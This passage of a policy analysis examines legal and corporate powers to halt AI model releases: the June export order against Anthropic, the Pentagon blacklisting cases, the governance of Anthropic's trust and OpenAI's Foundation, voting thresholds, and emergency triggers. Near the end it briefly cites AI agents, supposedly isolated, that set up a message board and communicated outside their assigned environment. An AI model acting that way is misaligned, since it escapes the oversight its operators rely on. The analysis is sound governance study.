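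Before the letter was public, Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face. The later essay, written with the letter's text available, described its legal backing as "novel and uncertain". The order had its strongest legal basis where it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who handled the weights directly, some of whom may have been the people best placed to repair the safeguards.

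Other existing statutes don't fit much better. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most US sanctions, covers some cloud services but bars controls on "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers. The Defense Production Act lets a president direct industry to supply what national defence needs. In their May article *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) found no clear basis in that act for compulsory testing before release, and thought courts would probably reject the sanctions law as a basis too.

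A deeper problem is that export law restricts access by nationality, while the danger didn't depend on the user's nationality. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one. The order removed the hazard only because Anthropic had no technical way to cut off foreign users alone. If it had been able to identify them, it could have complied fully and still left the supposedly dangerous model running for everyone in the United States.

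### Why no court ruled on it

Anthropic complied under protest and negotiated. The legal challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American firm with Canadian developers, which sued the US government on 23 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). The firm asserted a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws (MLex, 2026, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*). Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

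A short order can escape judgment in this way. American courts sometimes decide a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and too brief to litigate in time, but someone has to keep pursuing the case, and a customer whose service is back has little reason to pay for that. Export law also favours the government. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the ordinary statute on judicial review, so a challenger has to show that the department went outside its powers altogether or breached the Constitution. The question of what counts as a release therefore remains unsettled, and the department can make the same argument again.

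### From an order to a request

Ten days before the letter, on 2 June, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models before release. Government review under the order could last up to 30 days and would focus on advanced cyber capabilities, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance. According to Just Security, it invokes no statute, so it could not lawfully have created such a system. Perez concludes that the order provided no legal basis for the June action against Anthropic.

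OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was offline. On 24 June Altman told staff that the government wanted the model to go first to a short list of trusted partners and would be "approving access customer by customer" (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). The request came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy. OpenAI agreed and launched a limited preview on 26 June, the day of Anthropic's partial release, but said publicly that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, and the model came out the next day.

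The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found it still unpublished on 13 October. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could see it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) reports that several senators have written to the administration asking for information about the framework.

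The American power did well on the three tests of survival. The law is unchanged and no court has narrowed it. Lutnick, whose department issued the order, was still in office to relax it. The next developer, OpenAI, complied with a request alone, which is strong evidence of obedience. Its formal obligations were slight, and Perez traces the delay to voluntary testing agreements from 2024.

But the power did not stay within its original limits. Commerce had used a law about foreigners' access to technology. With GPT-5.6, officials were deciding which customers, including American ones, could have an unreleased product, and no export statute gives them the authority to do that. The power that survived is closer to leverage than to legal authority. It depends on developers believing that a refusal would bring another letter, or something worse, and no developer has yet tested it by refusing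 and suing.

The administration can fairly reply that the results were good. It got a safeguard repaired in less than three weeks, gained early access to future models, and delayed one launch by about two weeks, without a lasting shutdown. The Center for American Progress, a determined critic, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

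This approach weakened the power's legitimacy, because outsiders could not see what rule the administration was applying. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, an adviser in the Biden administration, calling the approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". The motive was also in doubt, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in February after a quarrel over military uses of Claude. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, later celebrated the export order as vindication of that decision, and Just Security reported speculation that the government was singling the company out. Hegseth's remark doesn't prove that, but anyone resisting a future order could cite it. Anthropic and OpenAI, though fierce competitors, both asked for a codified process to replace case-by-case decisions. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a transparent statutory process,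 so its objection was to how the June order was made.

### The blacklisting in two courts

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic reached judgment twice, with different results. Anthropic could still train and sell models under the designation, so it was not a stop order. But it is another borrowed power, taken from laws that protect military systems against suppliers who might spy on or sabotage them.

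Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its services without the restrictions. Even a brief hearing would have exposed the conflict between these threats, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Formal designations under two statutes followed in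 early March.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 was unlawful. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a prior hearing without showing any urgency. Anthropic also did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. The government's entire written rationale was a four-page memorandum produced after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from its main technical claim, that Anthropic had backdoor access to its models inside military systems.

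On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the parallel designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted that over-restricted models might shut down unexpectedly during military operations. In April, the same court had refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026),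 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Washington case was about procurement, so it is weak evidence that judges will tolerate a loosely fitting statute when national security is at stake. Even Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, but a government claims much more power when it orders a product taken away from hundreds of millions of people. The California ruling shows that officials' conduct can be used as evidence of their motive. They had kept pursuing a contract with the company they had just called a threat, and the judge used that against them.

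### Losing on the reasons and losing on the authority

Two older American cases show what happens to the holder of an emergency power after a defeat in court. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and began a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. At the end of May the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, imposed a six-month moratorium on drilling in more than 500 feet of water, which stopped work at 33 wells. The offshore drilling statute gave him a purpose-built power, as it lets the department suspend operations that threaten serious harm to life or the environment.

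Companies that served the rigs sued in *Hornbeck v. Salazar*, and within a month a federal judge blocked the moratorium. He objected that the department had not explained why a failure on one rig justified stopping all the others, though he didn't dispute that the power existed. The department had also implied that outside experts supported the blanket halt, but several of them said publicly that they did not.

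On 12 July, less than three weeks after the department lost in court, Salazar withdrew the moratorium and used the same power to issue another, with a fuller record and better reasons. The new moratorium applied to rigs based on their equipment instead of the depth of water, although it stopped much the same rigs. He lifted it in October, ahead of schedule. The judge held the department in contempt for its conduct after his ruling, but an appeals court reversed that in 2012.

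In November 2021 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety at work, ordered employers with at least 100 staff to have them vaccinated against Covid-19 or tested weekly. The rule covered about 84 million people. OSHA relied on a provision that allows emergency standards when workers face "grave danger" from harmful substances or new hazards. In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked the rule by six votes to three, in *NFIB v. OSHA*. The majority held that Congress had given the agency power over the hazards of work, but people were exposed to the virus everywhere. It added that Congress must speak clearly when it grants powers of vast economic and political significance. The three dissenting justices thought the words "new hazards" were clear enough. OSHA withdrew the rule within two weeks.

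On the same day, the Court allowed a different vaccination rule, for staff of healthcare facilities that receive federal money, because the relevant statute concerned patients' health and safety. Both cases involved the same virus and a similar remedy, and the result depended largely on which law each agency had used.

If a court rejects the reasons for using an emergency power, the holder can try again with better ones, but if the court rejects the holder's authority, the holder needs a new law. The dispute over what counts as a release is about authority, so a fuller account of the Amazon report could not save the June order if the holder lost on that point. Losing might also damage ordinary export controls if the court read the deemed-export rule narrowly.

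### Choosing between borrowed and purpose-built powers

A borrowed power is most likely to fail when the holder needs it most. Let l be the chance that somebody litigates an order to a ruling on the holder's authority, and w the chance that the holder then loses. The power survives the courts with probability 1 − lw. Suppose w is 0.6. A brief order that costs the developer little may have an l of only 0.2, which gives survival of 88 per cent. A long halt to a flagship model costs the developer so much that it will probably fight the order in court, and if l rises to 0.8, survival falls to 52 per cent. With the illustrative values used earlier for the decision to stop (B = 100, C = 5, V = 40), the holder would issue the brief order once the emergency was about 10 per cent likely, but would wait for about 24 per cent before ordering the long halt. Counting the greater cost of the longer stop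 would raise that second threshold further. Small risks also accumulate, and after five brief orders the chance that the power is intact is only 53 per cent.

A purpose-built power lowers w. The law or charter that creates it should name the act it permits, such as suspending a model's release or halting a training run, and the hazard that justifies the act. It should cover everyone who could cause that hazard, which the June order did only by accident. It should also say what the holder must put in writing before or soon after acting, because thin records hurt the government in both *Hornbeck* and the California case. Bills in Congress would create such a statute.

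The same distinction applies inside companies. The safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent has a power designed specifically for overseeing releases. Anthropic's trustees would have to use their power over board appointments instead, which would turn a safety question into a fight about who runs the company.

A government has good reason to keep using borrowed powers until a statute exists, because legislation takes years and models improve in months. If it gave up its export powers tomorrow, it could only make requests of developers, and if Sacks's account is accurate, one such request has already failed. Ball and Frazier prefer voluntary testing by CAISI, followed by federal money to help the likely victims of cyberattacks prepare. That would be useful before a release, but it would not let the government stop a developer that declines to cooperate.

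The main objection to relying on a borrowed power is that its success removes the pressure to replace it. The administration now has early access and a say over releases without having asked Congress for either, and developers that want good relations with it have little to gain from a lawsuit. Hoefer warns that a series of individual decisions can become a rule before anyone tries to write one. On balance, failing to stop a developer in a real emergency is worse than setting an awkward precedent, so the power is worth keeping, but its holder should feel obliged to seek legislation after each use.

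An agency that borrows a law for an emergency order should claim only the powers that law gives it. The department could have limited its June order to users in the countries that § 744.22 covers, or to foreign access to the weights, and sought Anthropic's agreement for the rest. However, a narrow order might have left the bypass open to most users. The department could also have published its legal basis and an outline of the evidence within days, as *Just Security* urged at the time, and told Anthropic in writing what repair would end the order. Above all, it should have kept the order separate from the Pentagon's dispute with the company and from the terms of later releases. A developer that suspects an emergency order serves another purpose has a reason to fight it, and the California ruling shows that a court may agree.

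## Choosing who holds the power and how many must agree

A statute or charter that creates a stop power must also give it to somebody. The power's survival depends partly on whether the holder gains or loses when the developer does, how much the holder can learn without the developer's help, and how easily the people hurt by an order can replace the holder. No kind of holder does well on all three counts.

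| Holder | Independence | Information | Exposure to removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company directors | Often own shares, or owe their seats to founders and investors | Best legal access, but management chooses much of what they see | High, because whoever elected them can usually replace them |
| Separate trust | No financial stake, if well designed | Mostly second-hand | Low on paper; depends on who can amend the trust |
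| Single official | No shares, but perhaps a political quarrel with the developer | Government testers and intelligence agencies | Serves at the pleasure of a president or prime minister |
| Multi-member agency | Mixed appointments dilute any one interest | Own technical staff and legal powers to demand documents | Low where courts protect fixed terms |

A single official is the fastest of the four, as the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic showed, but outsiders can easily attribute an order to that official's motives. Multi-member agencies are meant to prevent this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, has five commissioners with staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. This protection depends on courts enforcing it. In 2025 President Trump dismissed members of several such agencies, and the Supreme Court let the dismissals take effect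 while the members sued.

### Anthropic's trustees

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose their own successors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that they do so by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee, and that they serve one-year terms they can renew without limit. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. The notice doesn't give the committee a veto, but it means Amodei learns in advance who will oversee her.

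The trustees have less AI expertise than they did in 2023, when the five included Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center. By October 2026, the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, was the only original trustee left. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the others as the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty. The former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) had announced in January, was no longer a trustee. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety.

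Trustees like these depend on other people to tell them that a test result is alarming. The company must notify them of certain actions, and loops gives two examples, transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring most of the shares. Neither example covers a dangerous finding in a model that stays inside the company. The board's safety and risk committee is probably the better channel. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, who both hold seats that the trust fills.

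Accounts of the trust's power differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, describes a trust that can block major decisions. But Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, found that the prospectus expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees could therefore block decisions only through the four directors they elect to the seven-member board. Zinner notes that one of those four seats carries an additional approval requirement, so the trustees can fill only three on their own, one short of a majority.

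It has never been easy to tell who can change Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company's 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, described "failsafe" provisions that would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained seats. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The charter in force before the stock-market listing contained no such override, so loops concluded that the override had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

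The listing changed who the relevant stockholders are. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a company owned by the seven co-founders one special share with 50.1 per cent of the general vote. Employees other than the founders receive another class of share, which votes only on limited matters. If Mowshowitz is right that these two groups can together overrule the trust, the founders at least cannot do it alone, which is a real protection. But executives and staff reversed the OpenAI board's decision in 2023 by threatening to resign, and at Anthropic the same two groups could use a vote instead.

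Anthropic has an argument for an override like this. The company has always described the trust as an experiment, and four or five trustees who answer to nobody could badly damage a company and its safety work. The founders may also know more about the dangers than the trustees do. It would still be safer to give the override to a court, a public official or someone else whom a stop order wouldn't constrain.

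The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained at the company they founded for 90 days. The board then divides into three groups with three-year terms, according to KSL. By default, Delaware law lets shareholders remove directors from such a board only for cause, such as misconduct. Unless the charter sets a different rule for the trust's directors, the trustees could gain influence over the company in the same year that they lose the ability to dismiss a director at will.

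Anthropic's legal form gives its directors some protection if they order a costly halt. Because it is a public benefit corporation, they may weigh the public interest alongside shareholders' financial interests, so a halt need not breach their duty. They may also favor shareholders and decide against a halt. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), experts told the Associated Press that the company has wide leeway to decide whether it is benefiting society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expected the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

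### OpenAI's Foundation and its committee

In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's directors must balance the two even on these questions.

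Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He may attend the company's board meetings as an observer, so he can hear what the directors hear without sharing their responsibility for the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California hold written commitments to these arrangements, so someone outside the company has grounds to object if it ignores the committee.

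Independence is the weak point. When the restructuring took effect, every member of the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, Altman included, so the people with the power to remove company directors were mostly those directors themselves. Three of the committee's four members also sat on both boards. The commitments gave the Foundation a year to find at least two directors who serve only on its own board, which would still leave the two boards largely the same.

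The Foundation also has a financial conflict of interest, because its shares, worth about $130 billion at the time, fund its philanthropy. A long halt to a flagship model would shrink its budget for curing diseases, one of the causes it has promised to support. Anthropic's trust avoids this conflict because its share carries no economic rights.

No dispute has tested either company's arrangement, so evidence of what happens when a parent company dislikes a decision has to come from other industries.

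### A veto that a resignation avoided

Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation bought Dow Jones, the publisher of the *Wall Street Journal*, in 2007. To win over the family that controlled Dow Jones, it agreed to a special committee of five outsiders to protect the paper's editorial independence. News Corporation could not appoint or dismiss the *Journal*'s top editor without the committee's approval.

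In April 2008 the managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, resigned after less than a year, saying that the new owners should choose their own editor. The committee heard of it only after he had agreed to go. It complained that the company should have involved it earlier, but Brauchli wasn't asking for help, and because he had resigned, the committee had no dismissal to veto. About a month later it approved Robert Thomson, who had edited *The Times* of London for Murdoch.

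The committee did well by the formal tests, since the agreement remained in force and the members kept their seats. But it could veto only a dismissal, and the owner got the same result by other means. A committee that can halt the "release" of an AI model has a similar problem if the developer can run the model internally, offer a limited preview or license it to a partner. The power should cover any step that puts the model to use. Any such step should be void if the committee hears of it late, because otherwise the only penalty for not telling the committee is a complaint.

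### Ben & Jerry's against its owner

When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the merger agreement created an independent board that chose its own members. The board had primary responsibility for the brand's social mission and integrity, while Unilever controlled finance and operations. For two decades, the two sides mostly avoided testing the boundary between their powers.

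In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories. The statement also said that sales in Israel would continue, which the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, said her board had not approved. The halt was to begin about 17 months later, when the local licence expired at the end of 2022. In the meantime several American states divested from Ben & Jerry's parent company, Unilever, or threatened to. In June 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to the licensee, who continued selling in the West Bank without interruption under the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names.

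The board sued, but in August 2022 a federal judge in New York refused to block the sale, finding the alleged harm too speculative. The parties settled that December. In November 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had suppressed its statements about Gaza in breach of the settlement. A few months later it alleged that Unilever was removing the brand's chief executive over his support for the social mission, without the consultation that the merger agreement required. Unilever then spun off its ice-cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. In December 2025 new governance rules limited the independent directors to nine years' service, which put Mittal out of office and made two colleagues ineligible.

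An independent board lasted more than twenty years with little to dispute, then lost its chair within five years of issuing a serious order. The subject was unusually divisive, and a safety order might have had more political support. But some of the causes would also apply to an AI company. The 17-month delay gave Unilever time to arrange a sale, and the boundary between mission and operations let Unilever describe that sale as a business decision. Whoever can rewrite the eligibility rules can also remove someone who holds the power without dismissing them. Anthropic's trustees have no term limit now, but people able to amend the trust could presumably add one.

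### How many of seven should agree

A holder with several members needs a voting rule. Suppose that seven members judge independently, that each recognises a real emergency with probability 0.8, and that each mistakes a false alarm for a real one with probability 0.1. If an order needs k votes, the chance of getting them is

P(at least k) = Σ C(7, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)⁷⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to 7

where C(7, i) is the number of ways to choose i members from seven. Setting p at 0.8 gives the share of real emergencies in which the body acts, and setting it at 0.1 gives the share of false alarms that end in a false stop. The right-hand columns of the table change one assumption, explained below.

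| Votes needed | Real emergencies detected | False stops | Detected, with shared source | False stops, with shared source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.5% | 2.6% | 96% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 97% | 0.27% | 93% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 85% | 0.018% | 84% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 58% | 0.0006% | 62% | 2.0% |

A simple majority already prevents nearly all false stops. Requiring six votes instead of four prevents most of the rest, but it raises the share of real emergencies the body misses from 3 per cent to 42 per cent.

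Whether to require five votes instead of four depends on how often alarms are real. The earlier decision rule used illustrative values of 100 for the loss from an unstopped emergency, 5 for the loss from stopping and 40 for the value of keeping the power. With those values, if the power survives nine uses in ten, requiring five votes is better only when fewer than about one alarm in 450 is real. If the power survives only one use in five, that figure rises to about one in 80. Fragility is therefore a weak argument for a higher threshold, because a body that hears 80 alarms for each real emergency should probably improve its alarms first.

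Empty seats reduce detection more when the threshold is high. If one of the seven members is absent and the required number of votes stays the same, detection falls from 97 to 90 per cent with four votes, from 85 to 66 with five and from 58 to 26 with six. Anthropic's board is an extreme case. If the three directors whom the trust doesn't elect all opposed a halt, the trust's four would have to be unanimous, and four independent members with the same 80 per cent accuracy all recognise an emergency only 41 per cent of the time. With one of their seats vacant, as in early October 2026, the remaining three could not have ordered a halt alone against the chief executive's wishes.

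The calculation assumes that members vote according to their own judgment under any voting rule. In a 1998 article on juries, the political economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that they may not. Under a unanimity rule, a juror's vote matters only if everyone else is voting to convict, so a rational juror may take the others' certainty as evidence of guilt and vote to convict despite private doubts. Unanimity could then produce more wrongful convictions than a majority rule. Later laboratory experiments found some of this strategic voting but largely did not find the predicted rise in wrongful convictions. Members of real boards are also reluctant to cast the vote that shuts down a company.

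### When the members share a source

The judgments of an oversight body's members are seldom statistically independent, because the members read the same briefing, usually from the developer, and then discuss it together. Suppose all seven members follow the briefing in one case out of five and judge independently, as before, in the rest. If the briefing is as reliable as a single member, each member is as accurate as in the first calculation, but some of their errors now coincide.

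With a five-vote rule, false stops rise from 0.018 to 2.0 per cent. Raising the threshold hardly helps, because a misleading briefing can persuade seven members as easily as four. It can even make orders less likely to be justified. If one alarm in twenty is real, about 69 per cent of orders issued under a four-vote rule are justified, but only 62 per cent under a six-vote rule, because the stricter rule misses more real emergencies but prevents almost none of the false stops.

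Missing information is worse than misleading information in that neither changing the voting rule nor adding members can make up for it. If the developer withholds the decisive evidence in a quarter of real emergencies, no voting rule can detect more than 75 per cent of them, and the four-vote rule detects about 72 per cent.

The four OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman relied heavily on a memo built largely from one executive's screenshots, so their votes may have amounted to little more than one independent judgment.

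A designer gains more by giving members separate sources of information than by raising the number who must agree. Members could each have the right to question staff privately, and some could have their own technical advisers. They could also write down a provisional judgement before they discuss the case, which takes almost no effort and preserves whatever independence they had beforehand.

### Starting a halt and continuing it

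The threshold for starting a halt can be lower than the threshold for continuing it. A short halt called by mistake does little harm, but a missed emergency may do a great deal, which is a reason to set a low threshold at the start. As a halt continues, it causes more disruption and the evidence improves, and both are reasons to raise the threshold.

American nuclear regulation goes furthest in making emergency powers easy to invoke. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a reorganisation gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's emergency powers over licensed facilities to its chairman alone, who must keep the other commissioners informed. In 2011 the chairman, Gregory Jaczko, used them during the Fukushima disaster in Japan. Several colleagues objected that he hadn't properly informed them and that no American plant was in danger. The chairmanship kept its emergency powers after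 the dispute, though Jaczko left the following year after wider complaints about his leadership.

The best-known proposal for making emergency powers harder to extend is the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman's "supermajoritarian escalator". *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, proposed that a president could declare an emergency alone, but only for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend it for about two months. The next two months would need 60 per cent, the two after that 70 per cent, and every later extension 80 per cent. The rising thresholds would let a minority end the emergency by refusing to renew it, and a government that knew this would have a reason not to let temporary measures become routine.

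South Africa has a milder version in section 37 of its constitution. A state of emergency lasts no more than 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of all members, 201 of 400, and each later one needs 60 per cent, or 240. The Assembly must hold a public debate before each vote. The courts may rule on whether the declaration and any extension are valid.

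Section 37 of South Africa's constitution requires a larger majority for later extensions of a state of emergency than for the first, but no government has yet used these rising thresholds. When Covid-19 arrived in March 2020, the government instead declared a national state of disaster under an ordinary statute that let a minister extend it month by month. The state of disaster lasted a little over two years and included a strict lockdown, and the Assembly never voted on extending it. The government had good reasons for its choice, since section 37 also permits much deeper limits on rights. Still, the episode shows the risk of creating a power with strict voting rules when an easier one can achieve much the same thing. If an agency needs five votes to halt a model but can get nearly the same result with one official's letter, it may never hold the vote.

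Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge replied to Ackerman in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004). They doubted that anyone could separate emergencies from ordinary constitutional law. They argued that a formal emergency regime would encourage people to stop asking whether each measure was justified, because a vote had already declared the times exceptional. They preferred to debate each measure under the ordinary constitution. Frightened legislators might also keep voting yes, in which case the escalator would legitimize the measures it was meant to end.

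Ackerman replied that a crisis changes ordinary law. Judges tend to defer while the danger lasts, and their rulings remain as precedents for the next crisis. A separate regime with a built-in end at least limits the damage. The two positions are easier to combine for a stop power than for a country's emergency powers. The body that votes on whether a halt continues can also be required to justify each restriction in writing. Section 37 provides a similar check by keeping the courts open.

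Ackerman's voting thresholds do not transfer well to a small body. To defeat an extension in South Africa, opponents must keep 161 members from supporting it. In a seven-member body that needs six votes, the developer has to win over only two people, and it knows who the members are. Rising thresholds can also end a halt while a real emergency continues. Suppose the body needs four votes to start a halt, five to renew it and six to renew it again, and each member independently has an 80 per cent chance of supporting a halt in a real emergency. The halt would pass all three votes 47 per cent of the time if members judge afresh each time, and 58 per cent of the time if they never change their minds.

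If members vote independently, only about 6 per cent of false stops that win four votes would also win a fifth, so requiring five votes prevents most of them and going higher adds little. A reasonable rule for seven members would let three impose a hold of a few days, require four to extend it for some weeks, and require five for anything longer. With a threshold of three, the members would act in nearly every real emergency. They would also impose a hold in about one false alarm in forty, which is tolerable if the hold is short and they must review new evidence before extending it.

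### Why a large majority may not persuade outsiders

A supermajority reassures the members themselves. Nobody can later say that a bare majority rushed the others, and members who voted for an order are less likely to disown it, although Ilya Sutskever disowned OpenAI's removal of Sam Altman within days of voting for it in November 2023. People outside respond to other things. OpenAI's staff objected that nobody would tell them why Altman had been removed, not that four directors were too few to decide it.

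In 1954 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously, in *Brown v. Board of Education*, that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. Chief Justice Earl Warren had worked hard to get all nine votes because he expected resistance. The ruling was resisted anyway, and ten years later only about 1 per cent of black children in the former Confederate states attended school with white children. Desegregation sped up after Congress and the executive branch backed it with money and enforcement. Unanimity may have helped the ruling last until then, but it did not secure compliance.

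Outsiders probably care more about who makes up a majority than how large it is. An order looks less like a grudge when members from rival camps have signed it, such as one nominated by the developer and one chosen by a regulator. The rule could require at least one vote from each group of appointees, but this would give each group a veto. If the developer's group has only one or two members, the developer could block an order by winning over just those members, so this requirement is safer for a long halt than for the first few days.

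## Writing the triggers in advance

The wording of the question that members vote on affects how fast they can act and how well they can defend the result. The designer can give them a standard, such as "serious and immediate danger", and let them judge whether the facts meet it. Or the designer can set a measurable rule, such as a score on a named test, which leaves them little to judge.

Most existing stop powers use standards. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". Oddly, the same article demands more evidence for a gentler step, because the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk only after evaluating the model and finding "serious and substantiated concern". Companies also prefer standards when they bind themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that safety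 depends partly on developers being willing, or required, to hold a model back "when something looks wrong". *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei has delayed the company's next model by six weeks and could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Nobody outside the company could show whether this condition had been met.

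A rule is quicker to apply than a standard because its drafters have already done the arguing. The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow pointed out in 1992 that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so rules are more worthwhile for situations that recur often. That seems to favour standards for emergencies, which are rare and varied, but an hour of argument does far more harm during an emergency than it would a year earlier, and this shifts the balance back towards rules.

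Rules are easier to game than standards, because anyone who can read a rule can stop just short of its line or change what the test measures. Standards, however, are easier to dispute. Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the Fable 5 bypass in June, and a holder of the oversight power that wants to avoid trouble can likewise persuade itself that an incident is not serious.

A rule is usually better when the holder has to defend an order afterwards. A holder who can show a reading above a published threshold has much less to prove than OpenAI's directors had when they accused Altman of a lack of candour. But an order given below the threshold will look improper even when it is right.

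### The argument that nobody can list emergencies

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule have made the fullest case against specifying emergencies beforehand, chiefly in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) and *The Executive Unbound* (2010). They draw on the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who wrote in 1922 that nobody can anticipate the details of an emergency. On this view, the worst dangers are ones lawmakers did not imagine, so a closed list leaves the government either helpless or tempted to break the law. Lawmakers know this, so they write vague standards with generous exceptions. Judges then defer to the executive because they have less information and fear being blamed for a disaster. Posner and Vermeule conclude that elections and public opinion restrain a government in a crisis far more than legal criteria do.

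AI gives them good examples. Probably no one drafting triggers in 2025 would have listed a message board set up by 1,200 supposedly isolated agents. Perez treats the evidence that justifies a stop as a separate part of any stopping power, and notes that stopping an escalator takes little evidence because anyone can see the hazard. With AI agents, people disagree even about whether there is a hazard.

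But their argument shows only that a list will be incomplete. An incomplete list still speeds up the response to the emergencies on it, as long as a standard covers the rest. Drafters can also describe events broadly. A trigger for agents "acting or communicating outside the environment assigned to them" would have covered the message board even if nobody had foreseen one.

Posner and Vermeule gave another reply to their own argument in a 2007 article, *The Credible Executive*. They argued that a well-meaning leader has trouble convincing the public that an emergency measure is not a pretext, and can gain trust by accepting limits in advance. Published criteria are a limit of this kind and are easy to adopt. They matter even more for a corporate board, which faces no electorate and so lacks the political restraint that Posner and Vermeule rely on. Their original argument now holds only against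 a closed list, since a power confined to listed events could fail in the worst emergency.

### What one alarm is worth

Suppose a frontier developer is in a real emergency in one quarter of every hundred. Each quarter the holder runs a test that catches 90 per cent of emergencies and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of quiet quarters. In a thousand quarters there will be 10 emergencies, of which the test catches 9, and 990 quiet quarters, in about 50 of which it goes off anyway. The chance that an alarm is right is therefore

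P(emergency | alarm) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

Because emergencies are so rare, a test that sounds very accurate is right only about 15 per cent of the times it goes off. Making it catch every emergency would raise that figure only to 17 per cent, while cutting its false alarm rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would raise it to 48 per cent.

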